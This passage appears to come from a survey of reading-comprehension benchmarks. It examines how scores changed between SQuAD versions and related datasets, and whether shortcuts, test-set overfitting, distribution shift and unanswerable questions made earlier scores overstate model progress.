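The effect of text length is also hard to isolate. The original *LongBench* (2023) included a variant with more evenly spread text lengths, and models did worse on its longer texts. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) points out that length and task difficulty vary together in LongBench v2 because it uses real documents. For example, a long code repository may be hard because of its length or because it consists of code.

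*Flora* (2025) tests the same models on both versions of LongBench, but treats v2 partly as a test of skills that Flora's training method does not emphasise. Any difference between a model's two scores would combine the effects of the new tasks, answer format and lengths.

Even two scores on LongBench v2 may cover different questions. The 2026 experiments with Randomized YaRN excluded texts above 128,000 tokens and used some of the remaining questions for training, which left 131 for testing one of the models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for all 503 questions and for a filtered set of 416. The filter removed 40% of the questions about code repositories but none of those about long dialogues. A model that scored 60% on the full set could score anywhere from 52% to 73% on the filtered one, depending on how many of the 87 removed questions it had answered correctly.

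Researchers can limit this problem by reporting results for fixed groups of questions. *ATLAS* (2026) notes that LongBench v2 is officially divided into 192 easy and 311 hard questions. A later test, *LongBench Pro* (2026), rates a question as most difficult when at most one of five models answers it correctly, so the rating depends on those models. Revised long-document tests do not always produce a drop, and scores were higher on Zhang's revision of MMLongBench-Doc.

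### How the drops compare

The table lists the revisions with paired scores, using the best multihop design for MuSiQue.

| Revision | System | Retrained | Old score | New score | Drop | Human drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 to 2.0 | DocQA + ELMo | Yes | 85.8 | 66.3 | 19.5 | 1.7 |
| FQuAD 1.0 to 1.1 | CamemBERT-large | No | 93.3 | 92.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| FQuAD 1.1 to 2.0 | CamemBERT-base | Yes | 88.1 | 68.7 | 19.4 | Not measured |
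| FQuAD 1.1 to 2.0 | CamemBERT-large | Yes | 91.8 | 83.0 | 8.8 | Not measured |
| MuSiQue-Ans to Full | Select, then answer | Yes | 52.3 | 34.8 | 17.5 | Not measured |
| DROP contrast sets | MTMSN | No | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | Not reported |
| Quoref contrast sets | XLNet | No | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES contrast sets | RoBERTa | No | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| BoolQ contrast sets | RoBERTa | No | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | Not reported |
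| MC-TACO contrast sets | RoBERTa | No | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | Not reported |

Model scores commonly drop by 15 to 20 points, but the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the revision, as results for the two sizes of CamemBERT show. Human scores also fell wherever researchers measured them on both versions of a dataset. The human drop was 9% as large as the system's drop on SQuAD, 20% on ROPES, 45% on Quoref and about 80% on FQuAD 1.1, although the SQuAD figure also reflects a new way of measuring human performance.

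The few available comparisons show little change in ranking. CamemBERT-large stayed ahead of CamemBERT-base on both versions of FQuAD, and the best design on MuSiQue-Ans also led on MuSiQue-Full, where the next two tied. In one reversal, XLM-R-base, a multilingual model, trailed CamemBERT-base by 2.6 points on FQuAD 1.1 but led it by 0.9 on version 2.0 after extra training on SQuAD 2.0. The contrast-set experiments tested only one model per dataset, so they cannot show whether the edits would change a ranking.

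## Had scores on the earlier version overstated progress?

In the contrast-set experiments, strong models scored 15 to 26 points lower after small edits to familiar questions, which suggests that part of their original scores came from patterns in the old questions. High scores on SQuAD 1.1 could have been misleading in the same way if systems found the answers with much less understanding than readers credited them with. Researchers might also have tuned their designs to the SQuAD 1.1 test questions. Experiments on both possibilities support one conclusion about the size of a score and another about the difference between two scores.

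### Matching words and answer types

The question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" seems to require combining two sentences of the passage. One says that building went on in many palaces and churches, and a later one lists examples with their dates. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, point out that a system can skip this reasoning. It can use the word "when" to look for a date and pick "1688-1692", which appears beside "St. Kazimierz Church".

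They built a series of simple systems around the rule of picking a span of the right type near words from the question. The table gives the systems' F1 scores on the SQuAD 1.1 development set.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, from the first SQuAD paper | 51.0 |
| The rule alone, ignoring word order | 56.2 |
| A plain neural network that reads the passage in both directions | 58.2 |
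| The same network, with a mark on each passage word that occurs in the question | 71.8 |
| The same, with a second feature for similar and rarer words | 74.9 |
| The same, with information about spelling (FastQA) | 76.3 |

Marking the words that the question and passage shared added 13.6 points, more than all the later improvements combined. FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, almost the same as BiDAF's 77.3, although it lacked BiDAF's word-by-word comparison of question and passage. An extended version of FastQA scored 78.9, the best single-model result on the leaderboard in December 2016.

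Weissenborn and colleagues also read a sample of FastQA's answers. The rule fit 44 of 50 correct answers, but this is weak evidence of how FastQA found them, because a system that understood the passage would often choose the same span. The errors are stronger evidence, since 35 of 55 came directly from applying the rule. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged to support Buddhism, the system chose Tibetan Buddhism instead of Taoism.

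In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how well a model could answer from such cues by giving it only the first words of each question. The model, BiDAF, scored 77.2 F1 with the full question, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with only the first. For one question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail, the word "when" was enough because the passage contained a single date. In a hand-labelled sample, only about a fifth of SQuAD questions had just one candidate answer of the right type.

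For 76.3% of questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The BiDAF model scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest, so it did not depend on word overlap alone.

The researchers then separated out the questions that neither cue helped with. For these, the answer lay outside the sentence most similar to the question, and BiDAF scored zero when given only two question words. They made up 15.7% of the set, and BiDAF scored 45.2 on them, compared with about 83 on the others. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers used BiDAF's own scores to help choose the hard questions. Some hard questions were also faulty, as 4 of 30 sampled had several defensible answers, compared with 1 of 30 easy ones. Even so, at least one simple cue could help to answer about five sixths of the benchmark's questions.

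### Removing part of the input

If a system can answer without the passage or without the question, its score is a poor measure of reading. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked several benchmarks for this problem by replacing either the passage or the question with random material. The results for SQuAD were reassuring, because QANet, a leading system of the time, needed both to score well. Its F1 score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 with only the passage and to 4.0 with only the question.

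Other benchmarks were much easier to solve with part of the input missing. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, a system that saw only the passage exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 tasks. On the Children's Book Test, where systems fill in a missing word, one network was better at supplying verbs without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task by comparison.

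Their result is compatible with the evidence on word matching, because matching words requires both a question and a passage. It rules out systems that ignore one of them, but not systems that use both superficially. To test for superficial use, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues kept both but removed particular kinds of information (*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, 2019). They trained BERT-large on the normal training set and tested it on altered development questions, except in the coded-text test, where they used coded text for both training and testing.

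Without any question words, BERT scored 12.0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0, where it abstained every time. The last two columns below adjust for these different floors by showing the share of the gap between the floor and the normal score that BERT kept.

| What BERT received | F1 on 1.1 | F1 on 2.0 | Share kept on 1.1 | Share kept on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 91.5 | 81.9 | 100% | 100% |
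| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 80.7 | 98% | 96% |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 80.7 | 73.5 | 86% | 74% |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | 72.8 | 71% | 71% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 64.4 | 63% | 45% |
| Words replaced by codes for their part of speech | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62% | 29% |

BERT kept most of its score on SQuAD 1.1 even when the words in each sentence were shuffled, and it reached 82.4 when it was also trained on text shuffled this way. Deleting logical words such as "not", "every" and "if" lowered its score by only half a point. Changing the order of the sentences had little effect either. That fits a finding in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) that 49 of 50 sampled SQuAD questions were answerable, and 92% of those needed only one sentence.

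Scores on SQuAD 2.0 depended more on function words and word order than scores on the earlier version did. This is plausible, since a negation or a change in who did what can make a question unanswerable. But the revision did not make systems use more of the passage, because they kept the same share of their score on both versions when given only the sentence most similar to the question.

These figures show what the questions required but not how BERT answered them, since a system that can answer without grammar may still use it when it is available. People can often answer without it too. Of 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly, annotators judged all 20 solvable without function words and 14 solvable with the words of each sentence shuffled. The shuffling also left some word order intact in passages with long answers, because the researchers kept the answer in one piece by cutting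 each sentence into segments as long as the answer and shuffling those.

A score of 91.5 was therefore poor evidence that a system understood grammar or could follow an argument. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences gave more direct evidence of weakness.

### Repeating the data collection

A system could use shortcuts to score well on any SQuAD-style question. Researchers may also have fitted their systems to the official test questions. By 2019, teams had been submitting systems to the same test set for three years.

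Luck alone would inflate the best score slightly. Suppose 100 teams submitted equally good systems, and each score had a margin of error of ±0.6 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest system would score about 0.8 points too high. In practice the errors are correlated because all the systems answer the same questions, so the inflation is smaller. It would be larger only if teams repeatedly adapted their designs to the test results.

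Miller and colleagues tested for this by building new test sets with SQuAD's procedure and, where possible, its original code. For the first, they drew 48 more articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and used the text as it stood around June 2016. The others came from *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team matched passage lengths to SQuAD's.

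Two details differed from the original. The crowdworkers came directly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, because the intermediary platform had closed, and they wrote questions for at most five paragraphs rather than a whole article.

More than 100 systems from the leaderboard then answered the new questions as frozen models, with their original weights and settings.

The researchers' formula splits a change in score into the effects of tuning to the old test (the adaptivity gap), a different population of questions (the distribution gap) and chance. Nobody could have tuned a system to the new sets, so comparing scores on two of them removes the adaptivity gap. A standard BERT-large system scored 92.7 on the old test, 90.8 on new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on Amazon questions. About 10 points of its 11.9-point drop on Amazon therefore come from the change of text, and the other 1.9 come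 from everything that also affected the new Wikipedia set, including any tuning.

### New questions about Wikipedia

The systems' scores on the new Wikipedia questions were close to their old scores. They differed by 1.5 F1 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the systems.

| System | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on new Wikipedia questions | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
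| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 1.9 | 8 | 9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 2.1 | 42 | 45 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 2.7 | 62 | 71 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.7 | 85 | 88 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 2.7 | – | – |

Miller and colleagues found that systems' scores on new questions rose in a nearly perfect straight line with their scores on the old ones. The R² was 0.99, where 1 means that the old score predicts the new one exactly. If teams had gradually fitted their systems to the test, the line would bend, because later systems would gain on the old questions while their scores on new ones levelled off. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of overfitting to the test set.

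The line's slope was 0.92, so a gain of 10 points on the old test corresponded to 9.2 on the new one. The smaller gain was probably due to slightly worse questions or reference answers in the new test, although tuning to the old test could explain why XLNet lost more than BiDAF. People also lost 2.7 points, as much as XLNet, and they had no leaderboard to tune to. When the researchers removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the systems' scores rose by an average of 0.86.

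The researchers also compared the systems' scores on SQuAD's public development set with their scores on the secret test set. The scores agreed closely except for three systems that scored far higher on the development set because their developers had trained them on its questions. Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal when a system has been trained on the questions used to evaluate it, at least when the gap is this large. Developers could not train on the official test questions because those were kept secret.

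Tuning to the SQuAD 1.1 test set could explain only a small part of DocQA + ELMo's 19.5-point drop on SQuAD 2.0. A system that combines the same parts, BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, lost 2.1 points on new questions of the kind in SQuAD 1.1.

### New kinds of text

The systems did much worse on two of the other three sources, while people's scores barely changed.

| New test set | Questions | Average drop of the systems | Drop of BERT-large | Drop of people | Slope | R² |
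|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The researchers provided the human scores themselves by answering about 1,000 questions from each set. Their scores dropped only slightly, so ambiguous questions or bad answer keys are unlikely to have caused the systems' large drops. On SQuAD 1.1, which uses Wikipedia text, XLNet and the researchers both scored 95.1. On Amazon reviews of kitchen goods, XLNet scored 81.7, about 10 points below the researchers' 92.1.

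A slope above 1 means that better systems lost fewer points. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF fell 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, nearly twice as much as BERT-large. BERT-large led BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD and 24.6 on Amazon. In points, SQuAD had understated how much BERT-large improved on BiDAF, partly because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

Rankings of the systems tested stayed broadly the same. XLNet fell from first to fifth on Amazon reviews, but BERT-large stayed eighth and BiDAF moved only from 93rd to 95th. XLNet was also the main exception on newspaper text, where it lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match. A close variant, XLNet-123, did not show the same drop, so the problem was probably in how XLNet handled the text. Standardising unusual characters and punctuation did not remove the drop.

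Training on more varied questions helped some systems. Miller and colleagues also tested entries from a 2019 competition in which teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best entry, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon text. Many of the others were no more robust than systems trained on SQuAD alone, and all remained well below human performance.

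### Why the usual measures of difficulty failed

The Reddit and Amazon questions might simply have been harder types of question. The researchers tested this with the three measures that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used for the first SQuAD: the type of answer, the difference in grammar between the question and the sentence containing the answer, and the kind of reasoning required.

For each measure, they calculated a system's score on every category of old question, then reweighted those scores to match the mix of categories in the new set. Suppose a system scores 100 when the answer is a noun phrase and 75 when it is a place. It scores 87.5 on a test with equal numbers of each. If places make up 70% of the answers in a new test, its expected score is 82.5, so the change in mix explains a drop of 5 points.

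On Reddit text, where the systems lost 14.0 points on average, the change in answer types predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points. The change in grammar predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and the change in the kind of reasoning predicted almost none. These predictions can't be added together, because the categories overlap.

One reason is that the mix of questions changed little. The grammar measure had a similar distribution in every set, and Reddit and Amazon had slightly more questions whose grammar closely followed the passage, which should have made those sets easier. A few types of reasoning became more common, though. Questions that needed world knowledge to connect two different wordings rose from 8.3% of the SQuAD sample to 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. Questions that needed several sentences rose from 8.9% to 16.7% on both Amazon and newspaper text, but scores hardly fell on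 newspaper text.

The calculation also assumes that a system does equally well on a category wherever the text comes from. Since the predictions failed, the systems must have done worse within the categories. A question with a date as its answer was harder for them in a product review than in an encyclopedia article, though both belong to the same category. The labels may also be too coarse to capture what changed, and those for reasoning come from only 192 questions per set.

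Passage length did not explain the drops, and removing faulty Amazon questions by hand changed the average score by less than 0.1. Scores fell less on clear questions, those that all the crowdworkers had answered the same way, but this does not explain what in the Reddit and Amazon text made reading harder for the systems.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Miller and colleagues' systems were all trained on SQuAD, so their results do not show whether the ideas behind those systems would help on a different benchmark. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) retrained 20 designs from 2016 to 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs of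 designs rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main difference from SQuAD | Agreement with SQuAD (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| QAMR | Much shorter passages | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.92 |
| NewsQA | News articles, and writers who saw only a summary | 0.87 |
| NaturalQuestions | Questions people typed into a search engine | 0.84 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | 0.77 |

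Even the lowest agreement among these six benchmarks, between NaturalQuestions and DROP, was 0.69. The designs that researchers had developed largely on SQuAD were therefore good at more than SQuAD. Agreement was weak on bAbI, where most designs scored close to either 100% or chance, leaving few differences to rank them by.

Two benchmarks can also give similar results because the same shortcut works on both. FastQA, built around matching words and types, scored 55.7 F1 on NewsQA, well above the previous best of 48.3. Liu and colleagues tested this idea with an artificial benchmark that required only word matching. Each passage was 150 random words. To make a question, a program took the words around the answer, replaced some with related words, dropped others and changed the word order.

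Models that weren't pretrained on ordinary text, such as BiDAF and QANet, ranked in nearly the same order on this nonsense benchmark as on SQuAD. Much of the progress on SQuAD before BERT may therefore have been in matching words loosely. Pretraining raised SQuAD scores substantially but gave no advantage on the random-word questions, so the improvement that came with BERT and its successors must have involved more than this kind of matching.

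A second artificial benchmark ranked both groups much as SQuAD did. Its passages were lists of facts such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and a system often had to know that two names referred to the same person, or that NASA is a space agency. Pretraining probably helps with such relations between words, and the same knowledge seems to help on SQuAD. This benchmark has no natural sentences either, so the agreement in ranking does not show that SQuAD tests everything people mean by reading.

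Rankings of general-purpose language models are less consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two related sets of mathematics questions when tested directly, but that their rankings agreed much better after each model was trained on the task. Liu and colleagues' designs all included such training, which may be one reason their benchmarks agreed so well. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of subjects in a test can reverse the ranking of two models.

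### Gains carried over better than levels

People concluded from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard that some systems were better than others and that the best systems read about as well as people. The evidence supports the first conclusion much more strongly. Improvements held up on new Wikipedia questions, on other kinds of text and, after retraining, on other benchmarks. The shortcut experiments do not contradict this, because a system can get better at both matching words and reading at the same time.

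The second conclusion was true only of SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia. A system that scored 93 on those could score 81 on Amazon reviews, and less when someone had added a distracting sentence. The link between old and new scores was also weaker on adversarial tests. When Miller and colleagues ran their systems on Jia and Liang's worst-case sentences, systems with higher SQuAD scores still tended to do better, but the R² was 0.73, compared with 0.89 or more on the natural texts. Two systems with the same SQuAD score could differ considerably in how easily a distractor misled them.

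*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. The models' rankings stayed largely the same, but scores on the original questions seemed to overstate what the models could do. The problem appeared mainly on older benchmarks, possibly because the models had seen those questions in training. Secret test questions protected SQuAD's leaderboard from this, but its development questions are public and could end up in training text.

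Even the difference between two systems' scores is a less reliable guide to their difference on other tests when the systems learned the task in different ways. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question sets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Among models trained fully on SQuAD, a higher SQuAD score usually meant a higher score elsewhere, and the network's type and size had little effect on how well the score held up.

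Models given only a few solved examples in their prompt showed a different relationship between SQuAD scores and scores on other sets. The best of them scored more than 10 points below the best fully trained model on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other 15 sets. The trained model's lead on SQuAD reflected how well it had learned that set's own questions and answers. Awadalla and colleagues saw the same change when they trained GPT-type models on more SQuAD examples. Going from 16 examples to 1,024 raised the models' SQuAD scores, but their scores on other sets were lower than one would expect from that improvement.

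## What did models learn as they caught up on the revised version?

Models trained on SQuAD learned partly to read and partly to handle the particular kind of question in SQuAD. The same may be true of SQuAD 2.0, where systems rose from 23 points below the human score to just above it in under ten months.

### From 66 to 93

The first SQuAD appeared in June 2016. According to Stanford's leaderboard, an ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia passed the human exact-match score on version 1.1 in January 2018. nlnet, another ensemble from the same laboratory, passed the human F1 score that September, 27 months after SQuAD's release. On SQuAD 2.0, one entry passed both human scores in March 2019. The table lists some of the record scores.

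| Date | Record entry on SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | Distance from the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | DocQA + ELMo | 66.3 | −23.2 |
| September 2018 | nlnet | 77.1 | −12.4 |
| November 2018 | BERT | 83.1 | −6.4 |
| January 2019 | BERT + MMFT + ADA (ensemble) | 87.6 | −1.8 |
| March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (ensemble) | 89.5 | +0.02 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT (ensemble) | 92.2 | +2.8 |
| April 2020 | SA-Net on ALBERT (ensemble) | 93.0 | +3.6 |
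| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 93.2 | +3.8 |

Models closed nearly three quarters of the gap to the human score in the first five months. The March 2019 ensemble led the human score by 0.02 points, or about two questions out of 8,862, so the exact date when models overtook humans means little. In July 2019, RoBERTa became the first single model to pass the human F1, though it fell one question short of the human exact-match score. After April 2020 the record rose by only 0.2 points.

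### Pretraining and answer-checking components

Teams tried to raise their SQuAD 2.0 scores by using stronger pretrained models and by adding verifiers, such as the one from Hu and colleagues. A verifier checks a proposed answer or separately judges whether the question has an answer.

Pretraining on ordinary text raised scores substantially. DocQA scored 62.3 without ELMo and 66.3 with it. Alibaba's SLQA+ scored 74.4 in August 2018 and 80.2 in November when combined with BERT, although the team also had over two months to make other improvements. Two later successors to BERT, ALBERT and ELECTRA, scored 90.9 and 91.4 as single models with no named additions.

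The gains from checking components were much smaller. The table compares single models, mostly from different teams.

| Pretrained model | F1 alone | Added component | F1 with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.1 | NeurQuRI | 84.3 | +1.3 |
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | Verify | 89.6 | −0.2 |
| ALBERT | 90.9 | SFVerifier | 90.8 | −0.1 |
| ALBERT | 90.9 | Retro-Reader | 91.4 | +0.5 |
| ELECTRA | 91.4 | Retro-Reader | 92.1 | +0.7 |

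Differences this small could come from ordinary tuning. An anonymous team's BERT with no named additions scored 84.8, and the tuned version from Facebook and the University of Washington scored 85.9. Checking components may have helped weaker systems more. DocQA with NeurQuRI scored 71.7, at least 5 points above the original DocQA entries, though better tuning may also explain part of that gain.

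Models also improved by training on extra questions. The score of Google's BERT rose from 83.1 to 85.8 when the team used machine-generated questions, a method it called synthetic self-training. Davis describes another BERT-based system that trained on machine-written unanswerable questions and reached 83.

ELECTRA, a plain pretrained model, scored 91.4 after training on SQuAD 2.0. The highest score of any system is 93.2, so verifiers, ensembles and everything else added less than 2 points.

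### Finding answers or judging whether there is one

Systems improved on SQuAD 2.0 mostly by judging more accurately whether the passage contains an answer, and less by finding the right span more often.

Models got better at judging whether a question was answerable. Hu and colleagues' 2018 reader was right 77% of the time. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) reports 94.1% for the much stronger Retro-Reader.

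Models improved much less at finding answer spans. Hu and colleagues' reader scored 86.8 F1 on the answerable questions when it had to answer, and RoBERTa scored 91.4 under the same condition in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. If the older reader had found spans as well as RoBERTa but abstained on the same questions as before, its overall score would have risen by roughly 2 points, but it trailed Retro-Reader by about 17 on the development set.

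Better judgement might reflect closer reading, or it might reflect familiarity with the way SQuAD's crowdworkers made questions unanswerable.

### Unanswerable by design

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 lack answers for different reasons than those that come up in conversation. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) sorted the unanswerable questions for 50 random passages from SQuAD 2.0 and from each of two conversational datasets, QuAC and CoQA. The person asking can see the passage in CoQA but not in QuAC, and only 0.5% of the sampled CoQA questions were marked unanswerable.

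| Type | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | A nonsensical combination of names or invented terms | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise | Asking when a correlation is positive, though the passage calls it strictly negative | 21.3% | 0% |
| Topic error | Asking about California when the article is about Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | Asking for January's record high when an article on temperature extremes omits it | 16.1% | 71.2% |
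| Negation | Asking who did not cause an event | 16.1% | 0% |
| Answerable after all | A labelling mistake | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most of QuAC's unanswerable questions are reasonable requests for something the text omits. SQuAD 2.0 has more questions whose asker seems confused, and Yatskar notes that some would be unlikely without prior knowledge of the passage. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites Yatskar's work for the view that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are generally easy to detect. However, Yatskar's counts do not measure how often a model detects each type of question.

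Asai and Choi did measure how well models detect unanswerable questions. They compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, which consists of search queries, and TyDi QA, which consists of questions by native speakers of 11 languages. In the latter two, people asked because they wanted to know something, and an annotator later looked for the answer in a Wikipedia article. The table shows how often each method correctly classified questions as answerable or unanswerable.

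| Dataset | Always giving the more common label | BERT with only the question | Full system with the text | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% | Not reported |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 86.9% |

The question-only result for SQuAD 2.0 shows that a question's wording hints at whether it is answerable, since a model without the passage should otherwise be right only half the time. But adding the passage raised the score by 31 points, so the 94.1% can't come mainly from cues in the question. Asai and Choi suggest that the crowdworkers managed to make unanswerable questions look like answerable ones.

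On the naturally occurring questions, the text raised scores by only about 9 or 10 points. The task is harder partly because an article in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average, while SQuAD gives one paragraph per question. The systems also differed, and the one for TyDi QA was a basic multilingual version of BERT. Some labels are debatable too. On Natural Questions, the system agreed with the reference labels more often than two people agreed with each other.

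Much of the remaining difficulty was in finding the right paragraph and deciding whether to abstain. On Natural Questions, the ETC model scored 57.4 F1 on short answers, about the same as one person (57.5). When Asai and Choi gave it the correct paragraph and indicated whether a short answer existed, it scored 68.3.

### When a changed question gets the same answer

A model that reads a question closely should usually change its answer when someone replaces an important name in the question. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) tested this with BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0. In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer",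 BERT still answered "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

Their program replaces names in a question with others of the same type, from lists that average 5,126 names per type. It searches for a changed question to which the model gives the same answer with even higher probability. The researchers left out questions on which the model had originally abstained.

When the search made one replacement and tried up to 32 alternatives, it succeeded on 34% of questions for the SQuAD 2.0 model and 70% for a model trained on SQuAD 1.1. Training with unanswerable questions therefore seems to have made BERT more sensitive to changes in the question, though the comparison is imperfect because the SQuAD 1.1 model cannot abstain. A larger search, with up to six rounds of replacement and 256 alternatives in each, succeeded on 54.7% of questions for the SQuAD 2.0 model. In a hand-checked sample of these successes,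 84% of the altered questions were valid and needed a different answer or none.

These are worst-case figures, since a single success among many attempts counts. If the 32 alternatives worked independently and equally well on every question, a 34% success rate would mean each fooled the model only 1.3% of the time. The equivalent figure for the SQuAD 1.1 model would be 3.7%. A single changed name rarely fools BERT, but a search through many often finds one that does. The larger search succeeded less often against RoBERTa, on 34.5% of questions.

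Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT to abstain on questions with randomly replaced names. The larger search now succeeded on only 18.9% of questions, but the overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5. The model's score on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0 to 80.7, while its score on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2. The two models had the same overall score, but the search fooled the original almost three times as often.

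The extra training also helped on other tests. With Jia and Liang's worst-case distracting sentences, F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, then tested it on passages with several. Training with altered questions raised its score on questions about numbers from 48.0 to 58.9. A model trained on passages like those in the test scored 80.5, so the altered questions only partly corrected the shortcut.

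### Resistance to distracting sentences

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble the passage but don't match its meaning, much like the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages. Training on these questions might therefore help a model ignore distracting sentences. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions* tests this with BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, each trained once on SQuAD 1.1 and once on SQuAD 2.0. The table gives their average scores on answerable questions.

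| Training set and choice of response | F1 on original passages | F1 with a distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, always answers | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, may abstain | 83.0 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, must answer | 90.4 | 73.5 |

When allowed to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 models did worse than the SQuAD 1.1 models, even on the original passages. Adding a distracting sentence made RoBERTa and SpanBERT switch from a correct answer to an abstention on about 20% of questions, and BERT on 15%. Without the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored 6 points higher than the SQuAD 1.1 models on passages with the added sentence. They had become better at rejecting the false answer, but when they could abstain, they often rejected the correct one too.

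The benefit extended to five other datasets. With a distracting sentence, the SQuAD 2.0 models averaged 42.3 F1 when they had to answer, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models. Without the distracting sentence, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored slightly lower than the SQuAD 1.1 models, at 53.7 compared with 54.5.

A second kind of added sentence, which repeated much of the question but inserted "not" before an adjective so that it clearly did not answer it, revealed a new weakness. The original answer was still in the passage, yet the SQuAD 2.0 models' average F1 fell from 83 to 25 when they could abstain. On roughly 40% of questions, they switched from a correct answer to an abstention. The researchers suggest that the models find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if it doesn't fit, without considering the rest of the passage. Sugawara and colleagues' experiments are consistent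 with this, since even when BERT saw only the most similar sentence, it kept most of its advantage over always abstaining.

### Abstaining on other datasets

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 often failed to recognise unanswerable questions outside that dataset, including very easy ones. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don’t Know?*, wrote 734 questions about the time or place of events described in short texts. Some texts contained the answer. Others contained only a tempting wrong answer. For example, one text says that a woman travelled to Mexico after losing her seat in an election, and the question asks where she lost it. In the easiest unanswerable cases, the text mentioned no time or place at all. The question might ask when a man was arrested, for example, when the text says only that he was arrested for his crimes.

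BERT-large had scored 81.0 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, including 78.4 on unanswerable questions. Sulem and colleagues tested it on the event questions, then repeated the test with a model that had first been trained on textual entailment, the task of classifying whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Event questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on entailment, then SQuAD 2.0 |
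|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| Unanswerable, with a tempting answer | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable, with no answer of the right type | 28.5 | 75.6 |

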